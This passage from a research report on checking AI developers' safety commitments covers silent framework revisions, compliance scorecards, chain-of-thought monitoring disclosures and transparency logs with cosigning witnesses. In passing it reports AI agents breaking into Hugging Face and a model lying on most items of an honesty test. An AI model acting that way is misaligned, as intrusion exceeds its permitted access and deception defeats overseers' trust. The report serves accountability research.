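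The 64% figure excludes Anthropic's five redlined revisions, whose silent revision rate is zero by definition. If all five were as small as the one Zhu traced, including them would lower the figure to about 60%. Zhu has no comparable measurement for other regulated documents, so it's unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

Human readers have found some of the same changes. GovAI compared versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and noticed that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks without giving a reason in the new version. It also pointed out that the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones, so some of the promises that Anthropic weakened in version 3.0 were already less firm than they looked. The weakenings that Stelling and colleagues found at Google DeepMind and xAI also fit the pattern, but Zhu used several of them as calibration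 examples for the coding, so the two studies are not fully independent.

These problems don't affect the individual examples. Zhu published both wordings of each changed commitment, so readers can compare them.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Neither California nor the European Union requires this now.

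The proposal would take developers little work, since they already have both texts and know what they meant to change. It would also make omissions easier to prove, because a witness with both versions could show that a specific change was missing from the list. A general statement about "clearer processes" is hard to disprove.

The main weakness is that the developer would still decide which changes are material and how to label them. Larkmoor could treat its switch from "will" to "may" as a matter of style and leave it out. Zvi Mowshowitz objected to a label of this kind in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a review of changes to OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI had removed sections telling its models to love humanity and be curious, and described this as deleting style guidance. Mowshowitz, working from a marked-up comparison, thought the deleted sections were much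 more than style guidance.

According to Zhu, a redline would satisfy the duty automatically. It would remove the developer's discretion but show far too much. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service that records AI companies' documents, counted 251 altered sentences between two July 2026 copies of Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5. Many of the changes corrected spacing, punctuation or page numbers, and the service found no apparent change to the safety findings. After a complete rewrite, such as Anthropic's version 3.0, a redline would probably mark most of the document. Zhu warns that a developer could formally comply by marking every edit without flagging any of the important ones.

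A rule requiring both a redline and a list of changes would be harder to evade, because readers could check the list against the redline for omissions. The rule would have to apply whenever a developer replaces the file, not only when it issues a new version number. Developers would also have to keep the old texts available.

### Replaced files and missing versions

Both gaps have already caused problems. The nine files that developers replaced under an existing label came from seven companies. Zhu judged the differences immaterial in eight cases. For instance, Anthropic added a link, and xAI deleted the name of one organization from a list two days after publication. Meta's replacement contained two material changes. It narrowed the framework's scope, and it replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario" in the condition for withholding a model from release.

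For each of the nine replacements, at least one of the two files Zhu compared came from the Internet Archive. A reader with only the developers' current websites could not have made any of these comparisons.

The three withdrawn versions of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic publishes to meet California's law, are the only known versions in the study that Zhu could not retrieve. No outside copy was available, so the public can no longer read what the framework required of Anthropic in its first seven months. The list of changes in the current text gives little idea of what the withdrawn versions contained. For March 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had revised its risk tiers in all four risk categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments", but it did not say whether the tiers had become more or less demanding.

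### Who keeps copies now

The Midas Project's Watchtower covers more kinds of document than Zhu's collection does, which has proved useful. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that the group noticed Anthropic had deleted several voluntary pledges from its transparency pages, apparently without announcing it. One was a promise to share information on managing AI risks with industry and government.

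Watchtower has no fixed measure of how much a change matters, and Zhu notes that it doesn't report how consistently different people would classify the same edit. Watchtower also mixes recording with judgment. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes it as a dashboard of both policy changes and violations, and uses its findings to argue for tougher rules. A developer accused of a violation can easily call Watchtower biased for this reason, though it doesn't make the record of an edit less accurate.

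METR's index is more neutral and more limited. It lists the labelled versions of a policy by month and links to each one, so readers can quickly find out that a revision exists, but it doesn't describe what changed. It also has only one entry each for versions 2.0 and 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, although Anthropic replaced both files after publishing them. Both replacements made only trivial changes, but a serious change would have been just as hard to spot from the index.

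The Internet Archive keeps the dated copies that the others often lack. Zhu also used its capture histories to establish which versions had existed. But it does not check whether a promise has changed when it saves a page, and it has only the pages that its software or users happened to capture. It is least useful for documents that are behind a portal or that a developer replaces within days.

Commercial monitoring is more regular. ConductAtlas follows 59 AI platforms, according to its *AI governance observatory*, and stores a time and a hash with each version. Its two copies of the Claude Sonnet 5 system card were six days apart, which narrows down when Anthropic made the edits. However, ConductAtlas hashes text that its software extracts from the document, and for at least one system card it did not record the software version. Someone who saved the same file independently might therefore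 get a different hash and be unable to confirm that the two copies match. Zhu avoided this problem by hashing the files themselves.

Each of these recorders works alone. If a developer disputed the date or wording of an edit in Watchtower, a reader could resolve the dispute only with a copy of the same page that another recorder happened to save at about the same time.

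## Conduct studies: scoring developers against what they promised

Comparing two versions of a framework shows what a developer has promised, but not whether it kept the promise. Several groups have used public information to try to check whether developers kept their promises. They have learned a good deal about what developers publish, but much less about their conduct.

### The 2023 White House commitments

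In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on their capabilities and risks. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies.

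The White House had worded the commitments too loosely to score directly, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the original text. To earn the point for "empowering" its trust and safety team, for example, a company had to identify such a team and show that it gave the team adequate resources or authority. Wang and colleagues accepted evidence only from the company's own public documents up to the end of 2024. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis, partly so that each company controlled its own score.

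The average score was 54%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds.)

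Two of the four authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. All four then discussed the rest. Companies earned about half the points, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. Agreement of 75.6% is therefore roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments and recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them.

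A zero in this study means the scorers found no public document that was good enough. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work and not published it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything about their compliance. Some signatories largely didn't develop models, so they had few model weights to protect. Companies also have a good reason to keep quiet about how they protect weights, because a detailed description could help a thief. But secrecy probably doesn't explain all eleven zeros. Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme against insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft described their access controls, so companies can evidently publish something.

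Points can also be misleading. The highest average, 92.2%, was for watermarking and tracing AI-generated audio and images, mainly because companies without models that generate audio or images got the points automatically. All sixteen companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but they did not have to show that they had shared anything there. Meta earned the child-protection point by working with two child-safety organizations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

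The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They may have been more diligent than the other ten, or just better at documenting their work.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on outside experts' judgment instead of a checklist. Five of its seven reviewers are AI researchers: Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China. The other two are Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, president of the youth advocacy group Encode.

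The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains. They used company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered. Reviewers gave each company a grade from A+ to F in the domains they knew best, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

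Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+ (2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) got a C, and Meta a D+ (1.32). Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades in the safety frameworks domain ranged from B− for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Anthropic had replaced its pledge with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Zhu's comparison of the texts is consistent with the reviewers' finding for Anthropic and Meta.

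Anthropic's overall score hardly changed despite this criticism. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had given it 2.64 the previous July. The indicators and panel changed between editions, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but an average over six domains can easily hide one weakened promise.

The reviewers also had trouble interpreting missing information. When they graded governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies that answer may well have better practices, but reviewers also have more to credit them for, and taking part in the survey is itself one of the indicators.

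The survey asked companies about their financial and governance ties to outside evaluators, which are hard to discover from published documents. The Index also reports OpenAI's disclosure that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This is useful information about conduct, but it comes from the company. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful".

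Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Mistral complained that the Index penalizes companies that release their models' weights. Customers can add their own safeguards to such models. Axios also pointed out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A worried panel might mark every company down, which would distort individual grades, such as a C+, more than the ranking.

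### Disclosures about models' written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers use automated monitors to read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about how well this works. They looked for five indicators:

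- **Access:** whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and learn enough about the model's design to tell whether it needs that reasoning for complex tasks.
- **Naturalness:** how easily a person can follow the reasoning.
- **Faithfulness:** whether the text reflects the computation the model actually performed.
- **Detection:** what share of harmful behaviour gets past the monitor.
- **Uplift:** how much better a monitor performs when it can read the reasoning as well as see the model's actions.

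No developer fully reported all five. The three companies each got full marks for uplift and partial marks for the other four, but a partial mark could mean different things. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI publish faithfulness tests with their models, while Google DeepMind has mostly addressed faithfulness in separate research papers.

Davies and Bearman chose these five indicators from 21 candidates, and the developers had never promised to report them. The audit therefore tests disclosure against a recommendation. One advantage over the White House study is that the audit measures disclosure itself, so its results don't depend on whether a company did the work privately.

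But a developer can disclose well and still conduct itself poorly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running. Davies and Bearman did not examine whether developers' monitors cover all relevant activity, so under their framework a developer could report an excellent detection rate for a monitor it had failed to switch on where needed.

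Reporting a problem doesn't oblige a developer to fix it. OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra and released the model anyway.

Most of the reported figures come from private tests that outsiders cannot repeat without the raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman therefore want evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent verification organization, to redo the audit with deeper access.

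### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A dispute over one OpenAI model shows how much an outsider can learn by checking a single promise. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its framework. OpenAI said it had no definitive proof that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required, and had therefore broken SB 53.

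OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* states that the company does not deploy High models until the associated risks "are sufficiently minimized". OpenAI had safeguards against customers misusing the model for cyberattacks. The dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, such as the model sabotaging research while OpenAI's own staff used it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written before the dispute, concluded that High cyber capability "probably" required these safeguards for large-scale internal use.

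OpenAI read the framework more narrowly in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It called the wording "ambiguous" and wrote that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It promised to clarify this in future versions. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, a spokesperson said that the model had not shown such autonomy on proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this.

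The system card gives reasons to doubt this defence. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It also reported that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had seen the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, which is relevant evidence even though it was not a test of long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked such autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

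If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI appears to have fallen short by its own account. It was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact, and wrote that this did not prevent harm in a way adequate for a "Safeguards Report" on internal deployment.

The case therefore depends heavily on how to read the framework. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, reported that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler had reached the same conclusion. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

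Outsiders could establish the text of the framework, the model's classification and what OpenAI said about its monitoring. They would have needed drafts and internal messages to establish what OpenAI meant when it wrote the rule. They also could not find out how widely staff had used the model before release, or what evidence the internal experts had seen. Even with all this information, an assessor could not have measured long-range autonomy reliably without a better test.

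It is also unclear whether OpenAI's note explained the existing rule or changed it, which matters because SB 53 has separate requirements for material modifications. OpenAI put its narrower reading in a system card without first revising the framework. A court or regulator might have to decide whether that was allowed.

A numerical threshold would have removed some of this uncertainty, but probably not all of it. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. The dispute was over which models the promise covered, even though nobody had to argue about the measurement.

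### What the scorers' agreement is worth

The table compares the three scoring exercises and their results for the companies that at least two of them covered.

| | Wang and colleagues | Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Davies and Bearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | White House commitments | Reviewers' judgment in six domains | Five recommended disclosures |
| Evidence | Companies' own documents | Company documents, news, benchmarks, survey | System cards and published research |
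| Scorers | Two authors, then all four | Seven outside reviewers | Two authors |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C | One full, four partial |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ | One full, four partial |
| Google | 76.7% | C | One full, four partial |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ | Not covered |

The White House study and the Index rank the four companies in the same order, except that they differ on whether OpenAI or Anthropic comes first. This is weak evidence that the two measure the same thing, because one in six random orderings of four companies would match at least as closely.

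Agreement among the Index's graders is harder to judge, because the institute publishes only the average grades and keeps individual ones confidential. Readers cannot tell whether seven people independently gave a C or split between B and D. Wang and colleagues published all 480 scores with reasons and sources, so readers can check any of them.

The scorers are also not fully independent of one another. All seven Index reviewers worked from the same evidence sheets, so an omission by the institute's staff could mislead them all in the same way. For safety frameworks, the staff drew on evidence from another nonprofit, SaferAI. Some reviewers also have personal links to other people and groups in the field. Revanur runs Encode, whose general counsel publicly supported the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's framework. Trager co-wrote a paper on unfaithful reasoning that Davies and Bearman cite,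 and is affiliated with GovAI, which published its own critique of Anthropic's policy. None of this suggests bad faith, but seven reviewers who share evidence and assumptions provide less information than seven independent witnesses would.

How much this matters depends on what they agree about. When several readers say that Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, anyone can confirm it from the two texts. Agreement about conduct is worth less if everyone is relying on the developer's word. Suppose that Larkmoor's outside testers had Heron for only two days and never called its safeguards adequate. Larkmoor would probably still get the point for external testing under the White House rubric, because it reports the testing in its system card. The Index reviewers would find the same claim on their evidence sheets. They could all agree and be wrong, while one outsider who had spoken to the testers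 would know what had happened.

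## Deployed systems: logs, cosigning and independent web captures

Outsiders cannot check what Larkmoor says about its testers without speaking to the testers or seeing their records. They can much more easily establish what Larkmoor published and when, and engineers have already built systems that do this for other kinds of record. Certificate Transparency logs the certificates that identify secure websites. Networks of witnesses cosign the checkpoints of other public logs, and a Stanford lab is developing servers that let several institutions save the same web page at once. These systems were designed for other uses, so none fits AI disclosures exactly.

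### Certificates that anyone can look up

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site. Firms called certificate authorities issue these statements, and nearly all of them can issue one for any site, so an attacker who compromises a single authority can impersonate the bank. In 2011, attackers subverted the Dutch authority DigiNotar, which led to false certificates for several sites, including Google, according to *A hard look at Certificate Transparency, Part I*, a post on the security blog Educated Guesswork.

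Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, then at Google, designed Certificate Transparency in response. Certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs. Site owners, or monitoring services working for them, search the logs for certificates that nobody requested. This lets them detect a false certificate but doesn't stop an authority from issuing one. Browsers reject a certificate that comes without evidence of logging, because otherwise an attacker would keep the false one out of the logs.

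### From a file to a checkpoint

A hash identifies the exact text of a file. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can stand in for the file.

Imagine a public log of AI disclosures in which Larkmoor's March framework is the fourth of seven entries. The operator could hash the whole list at once, but a reader would then need the whole list to check one entry. Certificate Transparency uses a Merkle tree instead. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes pairs of pairs, until a single hash, called the root, covers everything. In this diagram, each label shows which entries a hash covers:

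```
               root (1–7)
              /          \
           1–4            5–7
          /    \         /    \
       1–2      3–4    5–6     7
       / \      / \    / \
      1   2    3   4  5   6
```

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, the specification for version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency, define the two kinds of hash as follows, where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining strings together:

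- Hash of an entry = H(0x00 ‖ entry)
- Hash of a pair = H(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

If any entry changes, so does the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed summary is called a checkpoint. A reader who trusts the checkpoint can use it to check any entry in the log.

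To prove that the March framework is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof, which here consists of three hashes: those for entry 3, entries 1–2 and entries 5–7. The reader hashes their own copy of the framework and combines the result with the hash for entry 3 to get the hash for 3–4, then with the hash for 1–2 to get the hash for 1–4, and then with the hash for 5–7 to get the root. If this root matches the one in the checkpoint, the framework is in the log. The proof needs one more hash each time the log doubles in size, so a log of 1,024 entries needs 10 hashes and a log of a million needs about 20.

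The operator must also provide a consistency proof, which shows that it has not rewritten older entries. Suppose the log had four entries on the day Larkmoor published its framework, so the root in that day's checkpoint was the hash for 1–4. Once the log has seven entries, the operator supplies the hash for 5–7. A reader who kept the old checkpoint combines this hash with the old root and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had put the September text in position 4, the hash for 1–4 would have changed, and no set of hashes could connect the old root to the new one. The proof needs a few more hashes when the old entries don't exactly fill the left half of the tree, but never more than 11 for a log of 1,024 entries.

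Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data, as long as there are rules about what the log accepts. Certificate logs keep out spam by accepting only certificates that lead back to a recognized authority. A disclosure log would need a different rule, such as accepting only files from a list of developers' web addresses.

### How a split view defeats a single log

These proofs can all be correct and still mislead the reader. Suppose the log's operator wants to help Larkmoor and, in September, builds a second tree with the new text in position 4, recalculating every hash above it. It shows the original tree to visitors from Brussels and the new tree to everyone else. Both trees come with valid signatures and correct proofs. A reader outside Brussels would see apparent mathematical evidence that the framework had said "may" since March, and would be worse off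 than with no log.

Two readers who compared checkpoints would immediately catch an operator that had shown them different versions of the log, because they would have two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the operator. But readers seldom compare checkpoints. Educated Guesswork describes the ideal alternative as a laser that writes each entry on the moon, where everyone sees the same thing.

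Users can be shown a false log even if the log operators are honest. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, pointed out that someone who secretly stole the keys of one certificate authority and two log servers could defeat Certificate Transparency for a chosen victim. The thief would sign a false log and show it only to the victim, so the real operators would never see it. If the thief also controlled the victim's internet connection, the victim could not check the log with anyone else.

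### What a cosigning witness does

Syta and colleagues proposed having witnesses make the comparison before any reader relies on the log. A group of independent witnesses signs each new statement, and the reader's software rejects statements with too few signatures. To get a false statement accepted, an attacker then has to steal many witnesses' keys as well, or show the statement to an honest witness and risk exposure.

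*Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification that several current witnesses follow, turns this into a short exchange:

1. The log's operator signs a new checkpoint. It sends this to the witness along with the size of the last checkpoint the witness signed and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature against its list of known logs and keys.
3. The witness compares the old size with its own record. If they differ, it refuses to sign and replies with the size it has on file.
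4. The witness checks the consistency proof. If the log has not grown, the old and new roots must be identical.
5. The witness stores the new checkpoint and returns its cosignature, which includes the time.

The witness has to store only one checkpoint for each log, so a single machine can serve many logs that rarely change. It must check and store each checkpoint in one uninterrupted step. Otherwise, two requests arriving together could make it replace a newer checkpoint with an older one and later sign a different history. The witness can keep failed requests, because a signed checkpoint that conflicts with an earlier one may be evidence that the log's operator cheated.

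A reader who wants to verify the March framework needs the framework and a small file containing the inclusion proof, the checkpoint and the cosignatures. The reader's software already has the public keys of the log and the witnesses. It checks that the framework's hash and the inclusion proof together produce the root in the checkpoint, and that the operator and enough witnesses signed the checkpoint. It can do this offline, so nobody can interfere by blocking the connection, and neither the log's operator nor the witnesses learn who is reading what.

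If the software requires signatures from more than half of a fixed list of witnesses, two conflicting versions of the log can both pass only if at least one witness signs both, which an honest witness will not do. The number of witnesses needed in practice depends on how many could be dishonest or fail together.

A witness's first cosignature on a log is little evidence that the log hasn't been rewritten, because the witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare with the current one. Witnesses would therefore need to start cosigning a disclosure log on its first day, or at least before anyone has a reason to rewrite it.

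The cosignature is a statement about the log and does not show whether any entry is true. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)* gives the example of a log of firmware, the basic software inside a device. Witnesses can confirm that the log has only grown, but they cannot tell whether the firmware in it is legitimate.

Syta and colleagues originally suggested that witnesses could also make simple checks before signing, such as confirming that only one official file exists for each version number of a program. A witness that applied this rule to safety frameworks would have detected Larkmoor's September replacement as soon as someone logged it, because the new file had the old version number. Current witnesses don't inspect entries, which lets one witness serve almost any log. A monitor or a more specialized witness would have to do the version check.

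### Who runs witnesses

The number of witnesses is not the main technical obstacle. Syta and colleagues collected signatures from more than 8,000 simulated witnesses in about two seconds by passing them along a branching network and combining them into one compact signature. Attaching each signature separately works for tens of witnesses and perhaps a few hundred. A disclosure log has only twelve developers' safety frameworks to record, so it could easily use this simpler method.

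It has been hard to find independent organizations that will run witnesses reliably for years. Google's TrustFabric team developed an early network called OmniWitness, which covered several logs of software and firmware. Its volunteers had trouble keeping their software and lists of logs up to date. The team then built ArmoredWitness, a small device that custodians can plug in and whose software anyone can inspect. Transparency.dev reported that 15 were in use around the world, but that TrustFabric was the only "reputational unit" behind them. Signatures from all 15 devices would therefore depend on one team's hardware and software.

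More organizations have since joined, but many of their witnesses are not ready for serious use. In April 2026, Google had one witness for development and another for staging, the last stage of testing before full service, and was still preparing its production witness. In *Certificate Transparency*, IPng Networks lists the witnesses it runs as a courtesy and promises to support the testing one until December 2029. Geomys, which develops log software called Sunlight, also runs a staging witness. In *The Navigli Staging Witness*, Geomys warns that this witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs" and that no engineer gets a phone alert if it fails.

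Geomys also offers a service for testing other people's witnesses. The service, described in its *Witness Uptime Monitoring*, submits a checkpoint from a one-entry test log and confirms that the witness returns a fresh, valid signature. This helps find witnesses that have gone offline, but a broken witness that signed everything without checking would also pass. Someone should therefore occasionally submit an inconsistent checkpoint and check that the witness refuses it.

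### How logs have failed

Certificate Transparency has by far the longest operating record. Andrew Ayer, who runs the log-monitoring service Cert Spotter, counted 23 log failures from 2016 to 2025 in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*. Sixteen were fatal, meaning that the log could not continue.

| Failure | Number | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Log promised to include a certificate but never did | 6 | 6 |
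| Log missed its deadline for including certificates | 5 | 0 |
| Outage lasting several days | 5 | 3 |
| Log signed inconsistent checkpoints | 4 | 4 |
| Data loss, a wrong entry or a stolen key | 3 | 3 |

Only one of the 23 failures was due to a security breach. Most of the rest came from poor software design or operating mistakes. In 2016, for example, an operator reused a log's key for a test log, which made the real log appear to have two histories. Ayer estimates that safer software would have prevented 12 to 18 of the failures. Two conflicting checkpoints can therefore result from a mistake rather than fraud, although the log is unusable either way.

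Certificate logs give out a receipt before they add the certificate to the tree. *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice* (2018) explains that the receipt is a promise to include the certificate, within 24 hours for the logs that Google's Chrome browser then trusted. Ayer links five of the six broken promises to this practice of giving receipts early. The sixth, in 2024, came from a corrupted database. Newer systems avoid the problem of early receipts by giving the reader an inclusion proof. A disclosure log should do the same, since it could easily wait a few seconds before confirming an entry.

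A very small error can also make a log fail. On 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter downloaded 65,569,149 entries from a log called Yeti 2022, calculated the root and found that it didn't match the log's signed checkpoint. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021) traced the problem to a single bit in the hash of one entry, which a hardware fault or cosmic ray had probably flipped. The checkpoint had already committed the log to the wrong hash, so the operator could not correct the entry and had to close the log to new ones.

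A cosigning witness would probably have missed this. Once the wrong hash was in the tree, the operator could produce valid consistency proofs, and the witness would not have downloaded the entry to check it. Detecting the error required a monitor that read every certificate.

Web users noticed nothing, because browsers required each certificate to have receipts from two to five logs, depending on how long the certificate was valid, and only one of those logs had to remain in good standing. For the same reason, a witness should record each safety framework in at least two logs run by different operators.

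Operators also close logs on purpose. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, January 2026) sets out a plan to make a certificate log read-only, deposit copies in the Internet Archive and another archive, and then take the log offline. Certificates expire, so nobody needs their logs for long, but an auditor might need Larkmoor's March framework years later. The operator of a disclosure log would therefore need to archive both the log and its cosignatures.

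### Someone has to read the entries

Filippo Valsorda writes in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that transparency logs are "useless without monitoring". He built the keyserver, a directory of people's encryption keys, to demonstrate how little code a modern log needs. The first version did not stop the log from showing monitors an old checkpoint, which would have hidden newer entries. Valsorda fixed this by having monitors check the times on the witnesses' cosignatures. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* lists a similar problem as unsolved, because not every log can supply monitors with all the cosignatures they may need.

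Monitors have a good record with certificates. Ayer credits Certificate Transparency with exposing several untrustworthy authorities, whereas false certificates usually went unnoticed before. Detection is uneven, though. According to Educated Guesswork, someone will probably spot a false certificate for a large, well-run site, but the operator of a small site may not know which certificates it has requested.

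Safety frameworks are harder to monitor than certificates in one respect. A bank can recognize a false certificate because it knows which ones it asked for, whereas only Larkmoor knows exactly what it meant to publish. An outside monitor can detect a change in the text, but then has to judge whether the change matters, as Zhu and the Midas Project do now.

AI developers also face weaker consequences than certificate authorities do. Browsers can stop trusting an authority, which makes all its certificates worthless, and they gradually did this to the large authority Symantec between 2016 and 2018. Nobody has comparable power over an AI developer that rewrites its framework. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of log-based transparency, argues that publishing information does not by itself hold anyone accountable. One study it cites found that accountability weakened in England when the government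 replaced formal audits of local authorities with a duty to publish data. A log of AI disclosures would therefore be most useful to a regulator, court or auditor that can act on what it finds.

### Proving where a file came from

The issuing authority's signature on a certificate shows who issued it, no matter who submits it to a log. Larkmoor's framework is an unsigned file on a website. If a student logged it on 3 March, the log would prove that the file existed by then, but Larkmoor could deny having published it. Larkmoor could remove this doubt by signing its frameworks. Otherwise, outsiders need their own evidence of what its website showed.

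The Go Checksum Database addresses a similar problem for software. According to Valsorda, Google downloads modules written in the Go programming language over ordinary web connections, which leave no proof of origin that others can check. It logs the name, version and hash of every module version it sees. A programmer's tools then check each download against the log. If an author replaced a module without changing its version number, as Larkmoor did with its framework, the hashes would no longer match. But the log records only what Google observed, and a disclosure log with a single observer would be easier to dispute than one with several.

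Starling Lab's *Witness Servers* (2024) describes a prototype with several observers, designed for investigators who use web pages as legal evidence. The Stanford-based lab developed the idea with partners including Harvard's Library Innovation Lab. When a researcher saves a page, the system sends a request to servers at several institutions, such as Harvard's lab and the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Each institution fetches the page through its own infrastructure and stores it in an archive format with signed and hashed files. Investigators can then compare the copies. If only one contains a pop-up banner, they can show that the banner doesn't affect the substance.

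Independent captures would give witnesses much better evidence about Larkmoor. If three institutions had fetched the same file from its website on 3 March, Larkmoor could hardly claim that one of them had made a mistake. Their copies would also reveal a split view if Larkmoor sent different texts to different places. But the system captures a page only when someone asks, so it would not find the September replacement unless it also ran on a schedule. Larkmoor could also recognize the institutions' servers by their network addresses and keep sending them the March text. Some captures should therefore come from ordinary connections that the developer can't identify.

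The institutions' signatures do not fully prove the date of a capture, since someone who stole an institution's key could sign a false capture and backdate it. If each institution also put the hash of its capture into a cosigned log on the same day, a forger could not later insert an entry with an earlier date. The log would not help if an institution had fabricated the capture before logging it, though secure enclaves may reduce that risk.

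### Incomplete copies

A capture can have a valid signature and hash and still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, report that by October 2026 the register of Certisyn, a company that sells verification, contained 4,734 observations of 3,413 public web addresses. Certisyn excluded 82 of the addresses (2.4%) because its software might have read only part of the content. The software had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes for 74 of these addresses. For the other eight, it had cut off compressed data that expanded past the limit.

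A long system card with many charts could exceed such a limit. The witness would then sign a correct hash of only the first part, and a later edit to the last chapter would not change the hash. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that every important record state whether the reading finished, what set of pages it came from, and what the observer left out and why. Cosigning cannot supply this information, because a witness to the log would see only a valid entry.

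Certisyn also found 298 pages whose hash had changed between observations. In 294 of them, the number of bytes was the same, so a monitor that compared only file sizes would have missed almost every change. This is a good argument for using hashes, but the changes were not necessarily meaningful edits. Many web pages include a date or session code that changes automatically but keeps the same length, and this also changes the hash. Witnesses can avoid some of these false alarms by hashing the framework's PDF instead of the web page around it.

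The figures come from the register of Certisyn, which benefits commercially if people believe that simple monitoring fails. The percentages might be quite different for AI developers' documents. A witness could avoid most of the partial copies without much difficulty by raising its size limit and recording whether each download had finished.

### The Larkmoor case, step by step

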